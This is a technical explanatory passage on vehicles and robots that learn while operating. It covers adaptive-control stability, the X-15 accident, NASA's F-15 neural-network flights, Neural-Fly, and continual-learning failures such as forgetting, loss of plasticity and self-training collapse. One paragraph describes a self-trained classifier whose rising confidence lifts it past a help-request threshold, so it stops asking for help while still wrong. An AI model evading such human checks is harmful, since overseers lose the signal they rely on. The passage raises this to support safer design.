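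HOPAS would have provided the first evidence from these experiments about learning to control a satellite in orbit. In simulations, the network had to try poor corrections to find good ones, so the pointing error was large and erratic while it learned. It improved on a normally tuned controller only after learning had ended and its weights were frozen, and by only 0.0116°. That run took 150 hours, though Carrillo Barrenechea and colleagues thought less than a day could be enough. They aimed to show that learning worked and left better pointing for later.

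A satellite's schedule could make learning slower. OPS-SAT limited experiments to four hours at a time, so HOPAS would have had to save its progress and resume later. In simulations with a poorly tuned controller, these breaks increased the learning time from 146 to 198 hours, not counting the breaks themselves.

Late sensor readings could also cause the network to learn the wrong behaviour. If a reading is ten seconds old, the network may get credit for the effect of a much earlier command. The Airbus team therefore excluded the affected moments from the score and set the turning command to zero until a new reading arrived. They tested the zero command in simulation with the ordinary controller, but not in orbit with the network learning.

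The saved progress would also need protection. OPS-SAT's file system became corrupted in June and December 2022, and Labrèche and Mladenov blame radiation for corruption that stopped another experiment. Operators can replace a damaged frozen model with a copy from the ground, but weights changed in orbit may have no other copy. A controller that loads damaged weights could also act on them before anyone notices.

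The network that steered InnoCube did all its learning before launch. None of these flights tested whether a satellite can keep pointing safely while its controller learns.

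## How can a vehicle learn and act on it at once?

Aircraft have gone further than satellites in acting on what they learn. By 1967 a rocket plane was adjusting its own controls in flight, and learning software has since helped fly a fighter jet and several drones. Most of these systems learn how the vehicle moves. That task suits fully active learning because the vehicle's motion provides a label a fraction of a second after each command.

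### Predict, measure, adjust

The software repeats four steps, often 50 or more times a second:

1. Predict how the vehicle will respond to a command.
2. Measure how it responds.
3. Adjust the model's parameters to reduce the difference.
4. Use the new parameters to choose the next command.

Suppose a field robot has just unloaded a third of its weight. One unit of throttle used to give it an acceleration of 1.0 m/s² and now gives 1.5. Its model has a single parameter, p, and predicts an acceleration of pu for a throttle command u. The true value, p*, is 1.5, but the software's estimate is still 1.0. After each command, the software calculates the error, e = p*u − pu, and applies the rule

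p ← p + ηue

This is the same kind of gradient step as in shadow learning, but it changes the acting model. With a step size, η, of 0.1 and a constant command of 2, the first three updates are:

| Update | Old estimate | Predicted acceleration | Measured acceleration | Error | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 0.6 | 1.32 |
| 3 | 1.32 | 2.64 | 3.0 | 0.36 | 1.392 |

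The estimate, p, affects behaviour because the controller uses it to choose the throttle. To accelerate at 3 m/s², the robot commands 3/p units of throttle. With the old estimate, it would command 3 units and accelerate at 4.5 m/s². After three updates, it would command about 2.16 units and accelerate at 3.23 m/s².

To see when this works, let d be the gap between the true value and the estimate, p* − p. The error is then du, and each update changes the gap to

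d − ηu²d = (1 − ηu²)d

In the example ηu² is 0.4, so each update leaves 60% of the gap, which shrinks from 0.5 to 0.3, 0.18 and 0.108. The gap shrinks only if 1 − ηu² lies between −1 and 1. The stability condition is therefore

0 < ηu² < 2

The condition depends on the command as well as the step size. If the command grows to 5, ηu² becomes 2.5, and each update multiplies the gap by −1.5. Starting again from 1.0, the estimate moves to 2.25, then 0.375, then 3.19. With this step size, any constant command above about 4.5 produces growing swings like these, so engineers who tested the robot only in gentle driving would not see the problem.

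One remedy is to divide each step by 1 + u², so that large commands no longer cause large steps. The factor becomes 1 − ηu²/(1 + u²), which stays between −1 and 1 for any nonzero command if η is between 0 and 2.

The robot learns nothing about its throttle while the throttle command is zero. A model with several parameters also needs commands that vary independently. If the robot always drives its left and right wheels equally, the software can learn their combined effect but not which side is weaker. Control engineers call commands "persistently exciting" when they vary enough for the software to learn every parameter, and vehicles on routine missions often don't produce such commands.

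Sensor noise forces another compromise, between a steady estimate and fast learning. At a command of 2, random measurement errors with a standard deviation of 0.4 m/s² make the estimate fluctuate with a standard deviation of 0.1. Cutting the step size to 0.01 reduces that to about 0.03, but the software then needs 57 updates instead of five to close 90% of the gap.

### The X-15 accident

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that NASA flew to the edge of space. One X-15, the X-15-3, had a Honeywell controller, the MH-96, that adjusted its own gains in flight. A gain sets how far the control surfaces move in response to a given error.

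At high altitude the control surfaces have little effect, so the controller needs a high gain, but that gain is too high in the thicker air lower down. Suppose each correction removes 60% of an error in thin air. If the surfaces become four times as effective in thicker air, the same gain produces a correction of 240% of the error, which leaves an error 1.4 times as large in the opposite direction. An adaptive controller is meant to lower its gain before this happens.

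On 15 November 1967, Michael Adams flew X-15-3 to 266,000 feet (81 km). According to The Aviationist's *That Time an X-15 Rocket Plane Entered Hypersonic Spin at Mach 5* (2017), an electrical disturbance during the climb made the aircraft harder to control, and a slow drift in its heading became a spin. NASA's *The X-15 3-65 Accident* puts the loss of control at 230,000 feet and nearly Mach 5. Adams recovered from the spin but was then upside down in a Mach 4.7 dive. As the air thickened, the adaptive controller started a pitching oscillation that grew until the aircraft broke up, killing Adams, the only person to die in the X-15 programme.

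The controller didn't start the emergency. NASA had not required environmental tests of the onboard experimental equipment, and neither the aircraft's systems nor ground control warned Adams that his instruments might be wrong. But the oscillation destroyed an aircraft that had already come out of its spin. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program*, reproduced the aircraft's unusual behaviour in a simulation with a detailed model of the MH-96. They also used later theory to design a replacement controller, with the advantage of already knowing about the accident.

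The MH-96 changed its gains by a rule that engineers had designed, not by machine learning. The accident is still relevant because the controller changed its own parameters during the flight and used them in the next command, as fully active learning does.

### Rohrs's objection

Control theorists later proved that several adaptive algorithms were stable. Their proofs typically assumed that the model had the right form and only its parameter values were unknown. Real vehicles have motors that lag, frames that bend and sensors with delays, and engineers call such behaviour "unmodelled dynamics" when the model leaves it out.

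*Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1983) showed that small omissions from the model could invalidate the stability proofs. A command that oscillated at certain frequencies, or a persistent disturbance in the measurements, could make the gain rise without limit. The high gain would then excite the fast dynamics missing from the model and make the vehicle unstable.

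The estimate can also fail if the field robot responds one step late but the software compares each measurement with the current command. Suppose the command alternates between 2 and −2. The robot then always accelerates in the opposite direction to the current command, and the estimate moves from 1.0 to 0.0, −0.6 and −0.96, approaching −1.5. Because ηu² is still 0.4, the stability condition holds and the estimate settles smoothly, but on a value with the wrong sign. A controller that used it would accelerate when it should brake. If the command is constant, ignoring the delay does no harm and the estimate reaches 1.5.

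A persistent disturbance is a problem for controllers that raise a gain as long as an error remains. Suppose each update adds e² to the gain, and a sensor fault keeps e at 0.1. Each update then adds 0.01, so at 50 updates a second the gain rises by 30 every minute, although the vehicle hasn't changed.

Robust adaptive control, the field that grew up around such problems, offers several remedies:

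- A dead zone stops the learning when the error is below a threshold. A threshold of 0.15 would stop the drift in the last example, but the software would also ignore real problems that cause errors of 0.1.
- Damping, or leakage, pulls the parameter back towards its starting value. If each update also removed 0.1% of the gain, the gain would settle at 10. However, the pull continues even when the parameter is right, so it leaves a permanent error.
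- Projection keeps the parameter within fixed limits. It prevents runaway growth, but the value that a damaged vehicle needs may lie outside the limits.

When Rohrs and colleagues published their objection in a journal in 1985, the editor noted that it had "spurred much discussion" for years and added a commentary by the control theorist Karl Åström. A later reply, *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control* by Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, used a smooth form of projection to prove robustness to unmodelled dynamics. The proof covers linear systems with fixed dynamics and sensors that can measure the full state. A vehicle whose response varies with speed, wind or damage fits those assumptions only roughly.

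### NASA's three stages on an F-15

NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System project tested neural networks on a heavily modified F-15 fighter. The project began with a frozen network, then used shadow learning, and ended with fully active learning.

The frozen network gave the controller the aircraft's stability and control derivatives, which describe how strongly the aircraft responds to changes in its motion and control surfaces. The engineering magazine Tech Briefs reports that these flights ended in April 1999, after covering a range of subsonic and supersonic conditions. The aircraft achieved level-one handling, the best category, and engineers could change how it handled by setting new targets. The flights also provided data for the learning network that came next.

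In the second stage, NASA ran the learning software on board but did not let it affect the controls. One program estimated the derivatives from the aircraft's motion, and a network learned how they differed from the expected values. SpaceNews describes the estimation program as "passive" and reports that the team met its objectives by evaluating both pieces of software in flight, which is little evidence of how accurate they were. NASA's report on these flights is Williams-Hayes (December 2004), *Selected Flight Test Results for Online Learning Neural Network-Based Flight Control System*.

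In early 2006, NASA let learning networks change the commands to the control surfaces. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) describes a direct system, which responds to errors in the aircraft's motion without first estimating its derivatives. The second stage, run in shadow, had tested different networks.

The new system compared the aircraft's motion with a model of how a well-behaved aircraft would respond to the pilot. Three small networks, for pitch, roll and yaw, then added corrections, each essentially a weighted sum of inputs, with 23 weights in all. The software updated the weights 80 times a second in proportion to the error and the input, much like p in the field robot. It also used all three remedies from robust adaptive control. Damping restrained the weights, each weight had a limit, and dead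 zones blocked learning from errors smaller than 120% of those in moderately aggressive simulated manoeuvres.

The team simulated damage by locking the left stabilator, one of two movable tail surfaces that control both pitch and roll. When the pilot then pulled the stick back, the aircraft rolled more than it pitched. Two pilots flew in formation with another aircraft and rated the handling on the Cooper–Harper scale, where 1 is best and 10 is worst. Both gave the undamaged aircraft a 2 for precise tracking. The table shows their ratings with the simulated damage, by how far the locked surface was from its normal position.

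| Position of stuck surface | Pilot A, no learning | Pilot A, learning | Pilot B, no learning | Pilot B, learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 5, then 3 on a later flight | 3 | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| −2° | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| −4° | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

Learning sometimes improved the response in pitch. In Pilot A's flight at −2°, it made the aircraft respond faster and reduced the unwanted roll by about 30%. But Pilot B's ratings for precise tracking never improved with learning on, and in two cases he experienced a pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which a pilot's corrections make the swings worse.

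Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the oscillation to individual weights. One weight in the pitch network, which had grown to 0.33, reduced unwanted pitching when the pilot moved the stick sideways but also distorted the response in roll. In their mathematical model of the aircraft, moving a weight in the roll network from −0.15 to its limit of −0.5 removed the distortion. In flight, that weight hardly moved, because the errors in roll stayed inside the dead zone even while the aircraft was oscillating. A smaller dead zone would have let the network respond, but it would have made the system more sensitive to minor errors. Another weight, which affected pitch, did reach its limit, and this may have kept pitch from improving further.

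The pilots were learning too. Pilot A's rating improved from 5 to 3 between two flights with the same damage and no learning software, so the networks had less to improve than the team had expected. Without noticing, the pilots had begun to move the stick diagonally to cancel the unwanted roll. Diagonal movements command pitch and roll together, which could make it harder for the networks to separate the effects of the two, as with the robot that always drives both sides equally.

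The ratings can't measure the benefit precisely, because there were only two pilots and, in most cases, one flight per condition. Bosworth's summary of the F-15 results is fairly positive. He reports that the weights generally moved in the right direction, that turbulence and sensor noise did no harm, and that the safety system switched the learning off only after very aggressive pilot inputs. In *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, Burken, Hanson and colleagues describe later improvements to the design. They see potential in the earlier flights that simulated a loss of stability, but report "little or no improvement" with stuck control surfaces.

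### A few coefficients in strong wind

Neural-Fly, developed at the California Institute of Technology, also adapts only a few numbers, but it uses a neural network to make those numbers more useful. O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, divide the unexpected force on a drone, f, into two parts:

f ≈ φ(x)a

Here x describes the drone's motion. The network φ, which engineers train beforehand and then freeze, turns x into a set of features, and a is a list of 12 coefficients that depend on the wind. During the flight, the software updates only the coefficients, so it can't overwrite what the network learned in training.

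The training data came from 12 minutes of flight, two minutes at each of six wind speeds from 0 to 6.1 m/s. The drone recorded 36,000 data points, and training took five minutes on a desktop computer. Nobody had to label the data, because the team could calculate the unexpected force from the drone's acceleration and the known forces.

Because a drone leans into the wind, φ could have learned to estimate the wind speed from the drone's angle, leaving the coefficients to capture little of the wind's effect. Features that depended on the wind in this way might fail in a wind outside the training data. The team therefore trained a second network to predict the wind condition from φ's output, and trained φ to make that prediction harder.

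In flight, the coefficients follow this law:

da/dt = −λa − PφᵀR⁻¹(φa − y) + Pφᵀs

- The first term is damping, which pulls the coefficients towards zero at a rate λ.
- The second corrects the error in the predicted force, where y is the measured force and R reflects how noisy that measurement is.
- The third responds to s, which combines the drone's errors in position and velocity.

With one coefficient and no damping or tracking error, the law becomes da/dt = (P/R)u(y − ua), which is the field robot's rule in continuous form. The matrix P sets the step size, which grows when the software is less certain of the coefficients and shrinks as informative data arrive. The controller then subtracts the predicted force, φa, from its next command to cancel the effect of the wind.

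The test drone weighed 2.6 kg and ran the software on a Raspberry Pi 4, a computer the size of a credit card. The controller's calculations took about 10 of the 20 milliseconds in each cycle, including 3 for updating the coefficients. In each condition, the drone flew six laps of a figure of eight in a wind tunnel. The wind reached up to twice the highest speed in the drone's training data. The table gives the drone's average distance from the intended path in centimetres.

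| Controller | No wind | 4.2 m/s | 8.5 m/s | 12.1 m/s | Varying, 6.1–10.9 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, with slow correction | 10.8 | 9.9 | 14.7 | 21.6 | 28.2 |
| L1 adaptive control | 4.2 | 5.2 | 11.1 | 21.3 | 11.6 |
| INDI | 6.3 | 5.9 | 8.2 | 10.1 | 10.3 |
| Neural-Fly's update law without learned features | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.9 | 11.2 | 12.1 |
| Neural-Fly, features from another drone | 3.4 | 4.4 | 5.9 | 9.4 | 8.0 |
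| Neural-Fly | 2.9 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 8.7 | 6.9 |

L1 and INDI are established methods that estimate the unexpected force directly from recent measurements. Neural-Fly had the smallest error in every condition, on average 35% lower than INDI's. The improvement was smallest in the strongest constant wind, at 14%, compared with 54% in still air.

Most of the improvement over the conventional controller came from rapid adaptation rather than the neural network. The version without learned features achieved 68% to 83% of the improvement, depending on the wind. The network helped most in the varying wind, where it cut the error from 12.1 to 6.9 cm. This seems to be because methods that estimate the force directly always lag slightly behind it, while the learned features can predict how the force will change as the drone moves.

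The drone, which was 85 cm wide, could also fly through gates 110 cm wide. The wind-tunnel tests relied on cameras around the room to locate the drone, but it also flew outdoors using satellite positioning, with an average error of 7.5 cm in winds of up to 4.9 m/s.

O'Connell and colleagues prove that the position error shrinks to within a limit of

C₁‖d‖ + C₂‖ε‖ + C₃(λ‖a‖ + ‖da/dt‖)

where d is the part of the force that the features can't represent, ε is the measurement noise, and the Cs are constants. The limit therefore grows with poor features, noisy sensors and a rapidly changing wind. The term λ‖a‖ is the price of damping. Nobody can know d in advance for a wind outside the training data, so the proof shows that the error will stay bounded but can't say how small it will be.

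Rohrs's objection also applies here, because the proof treats each commanded force as acting immediately. On the real drone, computing and communication took 15 to 30 milliseconds, and the drone then needed time to tilt. The flights suggest these delays were tolerable for this drone at these speeds, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

### Flights in 2026

More recent work adapts more of the model. In *Adapting Neural Robot Dynamics on the Fly for Predictive Control*, Altawaitan and Atanasov (2026) trained a network in simulation to predict how a drone moves, then adapted all four of the network's layers in flight. Because updating every weight would have been too slow, they found the five strongest patterns in each layer's weights and trained a grid of 25 numbers for each layer that adjusts how those patterns combine. The four grids contain 100 adaptable numbers in total, about 1% of the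 network.

The update method also addresses the stability problem. It divides each step by a measure of how sharply the error curves, which in the field-robot example is u². If nothing else shortened the step, the estimate would go from 1.0 to 1.5 in one update, whatever the command. The software then tests the proposed step on recent flight data and shortens it if the prediction error would rise. This guards against overshooting on those data, but it can't guarantee better predictions in the next manoeuvre.

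The team attached a load that increased the drone's weight by 35%. The drone returned to its intended height in about seven seconds with adaptation but stayed too low without it. Adaptation also reduced the typical position error by 21% on a figure of eight (from 13.6 to 10.7 cm) and by 26% on a circle (from 13.4 to 9.9 cm).

The initial training used a desktop computer with a graphics card, but the adaptation in flight ran on the drone's own main processor, a laptop-class Core i7 that is much more powerful than a Raspberry Pi. Altawaitan and Atanasov compared their method only with the same controller without adaptation, so the flights don't show that adapting a neural network was necessary. An extra load mainly changes the drone's mass, and a controller that estimated only the mass might have done as well.

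The largest gains came from a drone whose learning ran off the vehicle. In *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World* (Ren, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the drone started with a cautious controller that flew it back and forth at up to 2.0 m/s. After about 100 seconds of flight, the drone reached 7.3 m/s.

Their software adapts both the model of the drone and the controller. It first uses recent flight data to correct the model, then retrains the controller in a simulator that starts from the drone's latest recorded positions. Finally, it speeds up the planned route if the predicted error is below a set threshold, or slows it down if the error is too large. When the team clipped the propellers and added 31% to the drone's weight, a single update greatly reduced the error. The drone then reached a new top speed, lower than when it was undamaged. In an inspection task with a fan blowing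 across the route, learning cut the flight time from 12 to 7 seconds.

Each round of learning took about nine seconds on a workstation with an Nvidia RTX 4090, a powerful desktop graphics card. The workstation also ran the controller and sent the drone 50 commands a second, so the drone depended on a continuous link. The trained controller takes only about 0.1 milliseconds to compute each command on the workstation and could probably run on board. Moving the learning on board would be far harder, because the whole drone weighs 192 g.

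Both 2026 drone experiments used motion-capture cameras to measure position, so neither shows how well the learning would work with the drone's own sensors. Ren and colleagues warn that fast flight can make onboard position estimates noisier and more delayed. The learning system could then treat a sensor error as a change in the drone and adjust its commands to correct a problem that doesn't exist.

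## What goes wrong when a model keeps learning?

Most of the drones that learned in flight did so for minutes at a time and changed only a few numbers. Learning for weeks, or changing thousands of weights, can go wrong even when the step size is small enough to keep learning stable. A model can lose old skills or the ability to gain new ones. It can also train on its own wrong outputs or on data from a broken sensor.

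### Forgetting

A neural network uses the same weights in every condition, so an update for one condition can make its answers worse in another. Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and both weights start at 1. In the old conditions, both inputs are 1 and the right answer is 2, which the model gives. In the new conditions, the inputs are 1 and 0 and the right answer is 3. Training on the new data raises w₁ to 3 but doesn't change w₂, because x₂ is zero. The model is now right in the new conditions, but its answer in the old ones has changed from 2 to 4.

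With weights of 3 and −1, this model would be right in both cases, but nothing in the new data pushes w₂ towards −1. Researchers call this loss of earlier learning catastrophic forgetting.

*Data-Free Continual Learning for World Action Model with Rectified Generative Replay* (2026) describes a real robot that forgot how to make a sandwich as it learned new tasks. Making the sandwich took four steps. Right after learning to make a steak sandwich, the robot completed every step. After learning one more task, it left out the steak and only put on the top slice of bread. Three tasks later it dropped the bread off the plate, and four tasks later it couldn't complete any step. These were representative trials, not average success rates.

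The usual remedy is replay, which mixes examples from the old conditions into the new training data. In the two-weight model, one stored example is enough for training to reach the weights 3 and −1. With replay, the sandwich robot could still complete its first task after learning four more, although it placed some ingredients less precisely.

Too much replay gets in the way of new learning. In *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026), robots that replayed old examples at a frequency of 0.05 lost 21.1 points on earlier tasks. They gained 1.5 points at 0.2 and 8.7 points at 0.5, but at 0.5 they became worse at learning new tasks.

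The choice of which examples to store also affects how much a model forgets. In *Memory Anchors for Continual Robot Learning*, Du, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that the most useful examples come from situations where an old task and a new one look alike but need different actions. Excluding 10% of these examples from the store made forgetting more than 4.5 times worse. This suggests that the survey vehicle should keep its pictures of the rock that looks most like shell.

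Another remedy is to penalise changes to parameters that mattered in the old conditions. The best-known version, elastic weight consolidation, minimises

L(θ) + λ Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where L is the error on the new data, θᵢ* is a parameter's old value, Fᵢ is its estimated importance and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the two-weight model, both weights are equally important. If L is the squared error and λ and both importances are 1, w₁ stops at 2 and w₂ stays at 1. The model is then wrong by 1 in both conditions. The penalty holds w₁ back, but it can't show that lowering w₂ would solve the problem.

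The penalty needs two extra stored numbers for each trainable parameter. That is 20 MB for a network with 2.5 million parameters, but only about 8 KB for a final layer with 1,025. The cost of replay depends on how many examples the vehicle keeps, and stored examples are often the largest item in memory. *Outlook Towards Deployable Continual Learning for Particle Accelerators* (2025) describes two ways to save space:

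- Feature replay stores a network's intermediate results instead of the raw data, as the small drone could do for its final layer, but the stored values go out of date if the earlier layers change.
- Generative replay uses a second network to produce imitations of old data, so the vehicle needs memory and computing power for that network instead.

Small computers can't always store enough to prevent forgetting. *Latent Replay Detection* (2026) compares methods for training object detectors on microcontrollers. Plain training scored 85.3% on the paper's measure of forgetting, elastic weight consolidation scored 76.8%, and replay within 64 KB scored 66.7%. Two methods with larger stores reached 54.2% and 48.6%, but they needed more memory than the microcontroller had. In an easier test, with only two groups of ten classes, the 64 KB method avoided forgetting.

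Forgetting isn't always a fault. Pavan and colleagues distinguish systems that must keep old skills from systems that only have to follow changing conditions, such as a pressure sensor that needs constant recalibration. A drone adapting to the wind doesn't need to remember earlier wind conditions.

In shadow learning, q can forget just as badly, but the vehicle still acts on p₀. Engineers can find the damage afterwards by testing q on labelled pictures of every old class. A fully active vehicle would have to carry those pictures and keep testing itself.

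### Losing the ability to learn

*Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes forgetting, in which a system loses skills it had, from loss of plasticity, in which it becomes unable to learn new ones. Even if a replay store preserves every old skill, the network may still be unable to learn the next one.

In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks on thousands of small tasks in a row, each of which was to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as cats and houses. The tasks didn't get harder, so a falling score meant the network was learning less well. On early tasks, networks classified up to 88% of the test pictures correctly. By the 2,000th task, they were at best slightly better than a simple linear model.

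The team also trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk. When friction stayed constant, the robot improved for about 3 million steps and then got much worse. After 20 million steps, it was failing every attempt. A robot that made 50 decisions a second would reach 20 million steps in about four and a half days.

One cause is that parts of the network stop responding. Many networks consist of units that output zero whenever their input is negative. If training makes a unit's input negative for every example, its gradient is also zero, and further training can't change its incoming weights. In one test, up to 25% of units had become inactive this way after 800 tasks. Weights also tend to grow, so a step of the same size changes them proportionally less. A step of 0.01 changes a weight of 0.1 by 10%, but a weight of 10 by only 0.1%. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*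 (2025) links loss of plasticity to this effect and finds that raising the step size again can help.

Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, resets a few of the least-used units during training. In one network, it replaced about one of the 512 units in a layer every 200 updates. Each new unit's outgoing weights start at zero, so adding the unit doesn't disturb the network's existing answers. The method prevented the loss of learning ability in their image tests. Pulling all the weights gently towards zero also helped in many cases.

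They found that the loss was worst in the smallest networks, which are the ones a small vehicle can most easily train. Adam, a very common optimiser, made the loss worse, so the small drone's switch to plain gradient descent may have limited it as well as saving computation.

Later work suggests that the original tests overstate how bad the problem would be in practice. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, point out that most tests switch abruptly from one task to the next. They repeatedly assigned new random labels to pictures of handwritten digits, and a network's training accuracy fell from 100% to chance after 50 tasks. When they blended each task into the next in small steps, accuracy stayed nearly perfect, with a minor loss after the 35th task.

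Gradual change probably doesn't protect networks completely. Dohare and colleagues also trained networks with just five hidden units on a problem that changed slowly, and the networks' errors still rose over time. Researchers disagree about the causes. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, write that nobody has clearly identified them. According to *Maintaining Plasticity in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), there has been little work on the problem in flying robots.

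The risk that a model will lose its ability to learn seems small for a single short mission. Dohare and colleagues' picture test used 3,000 updates per task, reaching 6 million by the 2,000th task. SpIRIT's cloud classifier trained for only 50 steps in orbit. Dohare and colleagues note that the loss may not appear over a small number of tasks. A vehicle that trains only a final linear layer has no trainable hidden units that could die.

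The risk grows if the same weights keep learning from one mission to the next, including in shadow learning if each new q starts from the last one. Engineers can avoid it by training a new network ashore on the old and new data together, which Dohare and colleagues describe as the most common practice. They can't do this for a probe that can't send its data home.

### Learning from its own answers

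A vehicle without labels can train on its own predictions. Tent, a method that Wang and colleagues published in 2021, does this by making the model more confident. It measures uncertainty as entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability the model gives to class i. If the seabed classifier gives sand, mud and rock probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, the entropy is 0.90. If it gives 98%, 1% and 1%, the entropy is 0.11.

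Tent adjusts layers that rescale the network's features. For a feature z, each layer calculates γ(z − m)/s + β, where m and s are the feature's average and spread. Tent recalculates m and s from each new batch of pictures, which can correct for a change such as darker water. It then trains γ and β to reduce the entropy.

This works while the model is mostly right, but lower entropy doesn't mean higher accuracy. Suppose the choice is between rock and sand, and the model converts a score, ℓ, into a probability of rock, p = 1/(1 + e^(−ℓ)). The entropy changes with the score at a rate of −ℓp(1 − p), so a training step applied directly to the score gives

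ℓ ← ℓ + ηℓp(1 − p)

The step makes a positive score more positive and a negative one more negative. If the picture shows sand but the model slightly favours rock, the step makes the model more certain of rock. Because all pictures share γ and β, the same step can also shift the model's scores for other pictures towards rock. A model that answers "rock" to every picture with complete confidence has an entropy of zero, the same as a model that is completely confident and always right.

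Rising confidence can also disable a safeguard. If the survey vehicle requests help whenever its confidence falls below 60%, training on its own answers can raise its confidence on the shell pictures above that threshold. The vehicle would then stop requesting help with those pictures, even though its answers were still wrong.

*RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) tested how models that keep learning perform over long runs. Each run used 7.5 million pictures, ten times as many as an earlier benchmark, with artificial noise, blur and weather that changed gradually. The models never received the correct labels. The table gives average accuracy for a standard image classifier at three levels of difficulty.

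| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Recalculating m and s only | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| ETA, which skips uncertain and repetitive answers | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA, which adds a penalty for moving away from the original weights | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb, which returns to the original weights every 1,000 batches | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

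Tent did far worse than the unadapted model. Among the earlier methods that train a model on its own answers, only EATA beat the unadapted model at every level. But EATA failed too on a different type of network, scoring 38.5% on the medium level, compared with 42.0% without adaptation and 50.2% for RDumb.

Resets work because they limit how long errors can build up. Recalculating m and s is also fairly safe because each batch replaces the previous values, so no error carries over. A survey vehicle taking one picture a second would need about 18 hours to collect 1,000 batches of 64 pictures, so a day-long mission would include a single reset.

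Many newer methods still fail over long runs. In *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) repeated the test with several methods from 2025. PALM scored below the unadapted model at all three difficulty levels. REM did well on the easier levels but scored only 11.0% on the hard one, compared with 14.8% without adaptation. ReservoirTTA worked when combined with a stable method but failed when combined with ETA.

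Lim and colleagues' own method resets the model only when it seems close to collapse. It measures how heavily the answers concentrate on a few classes and compares this with a running average. If the concentration is unusually high, it restores the original weights in the layers nearest the output, and in more layers when the problem is worse. The method classified 51.4% of pictures correctly on the easy level, 42.8% on the middle level and only 22.2% on the hard level. This was the highest average in their comparison for that network, although one rival combination did very slightly better on the easy level.

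Small batches also make m and s unreliable, because an average over four pictures varies about four times as much as an average over 64. *The Golden Subspace* (2026) recommends batches of at least 16 to 32 for its method, although batches of four gave reasonable results. In one test in *CAMA* (2026), accuracy with batches of four had a standard deviation of 4.09 points between runs. A correction for small batches cut this to 0.20 points and raised accuracy by 7 points.

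A large batch doesn't help if every picture shows the same thing. Hwang, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *The Batch Size Can Be One*, explain that m and s then describe the class instead of the change in conditions. This would often happen on a seabed survey, because habitats are large.

Hwang and colleagues designed a method that learns from one picture at a time. Before the mission, it calculates a target for each class from the original model. It then trains only on pictures whose features are already close to a target. It also stores one picture per predicted class, and restores the original weights if the model starts to put most of the stored pictures into a few classes. On foggy pictures, other recent methods collapsed in up to two-thirds of 100 runs, while this one never did. Three stored pictures would be enough for the seabed classifier, but a model with 1,000 classes would need about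 150 MB to store colour pictures of 224 by 224 pixels.

Learning from one picture at a time can also be safe but not very useful. The method in *Test-Time Adaptation by Causal Trimming* (2025) was stable in this setting but raised accuracy only from 41.8% to 43.5%.

Some methods from 2025 and 2026 do keep working, but the evidence for very long runs mostly comes from different methods than the evidence for single pictures. The tests used photographs from standard collections, usually with artificial damage. The list of classes stayed the same, and none of these methods could have added a class for shell.

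In shadow learning, q can collapse without affecting the mission, but the vehicle wastes energy on training it. High confidence isn't evidence that q has improved, because training raises that confidence directly. Engineers need labels from another source to judge whether q is better.

### Misleading data

A faulty sensor can make a model learn the wrong value and also hide the fault. Suppose the acceleration sensor reads 20% too high on the field robot whose throttle gives an acceleration of 1.5 m/s² per unit. The learning software receives readings of 1.8 m/s² per unit, so its estimate settles at 1.8. To accelerate at 3 m/s², the robot now commands 1.67 units and actually accelerates at 2.5 m/s². The faulty sensor reads this as 3 m/s², which matches the prediction, so the software detects no error.

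With a frozen model, the same fault would cause a steady 20% mismatch between prediction and measurement, which a monitor could detect. A learning model removes that warning and stays wrong for a while even after the sensor recovers.

Labels can be misleading in the same way. The small drone's software treated people as stationary, so its labels were wrong whenever a person moved unexpectedly, even though no sensor had failed.

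A second sensor that fails for different reasons is probably the most useful defence. The field robot could compare its acceleration sensor with the speed of its wheels and stop learning when they disagree. Without a second sensor, the software can limit the influence of a few bad readings by using the median instead of the average. If nine readings are 1.5 and one is 15, the average is 2.85 but the median is 1.5. The median won't help if a sensor reads high every time.

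Limiting the size of each update doesn't stop a persistent fault from moving a parameter far from its starting value. If each update can raise the parameter by at most 1%, 70 updates of that size will double it. The software therefore also needs a limit on the total change from the starting value.

An adversary might try to feed a vehicle misleading data, and the same defences apply. The vehicle should also accept labels only from senders it can authenticate, and it shouldn't let any one source supply most of the training data. Engineers can test each update on a set of trusted examples that the learning software can't alter, but these tests can't reveal damage in situations the examples don't cover. Engineers should also record which data went into each version, so that they can remove bad examples and retrain.

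Training can use the same bad example from a replay store many times. Hwang and colleagues permanently set each picture's label when the picture enters the store, so a model that drifts later can't change it. But the label comes from the model's own prediction, so it could be wrong from the start.

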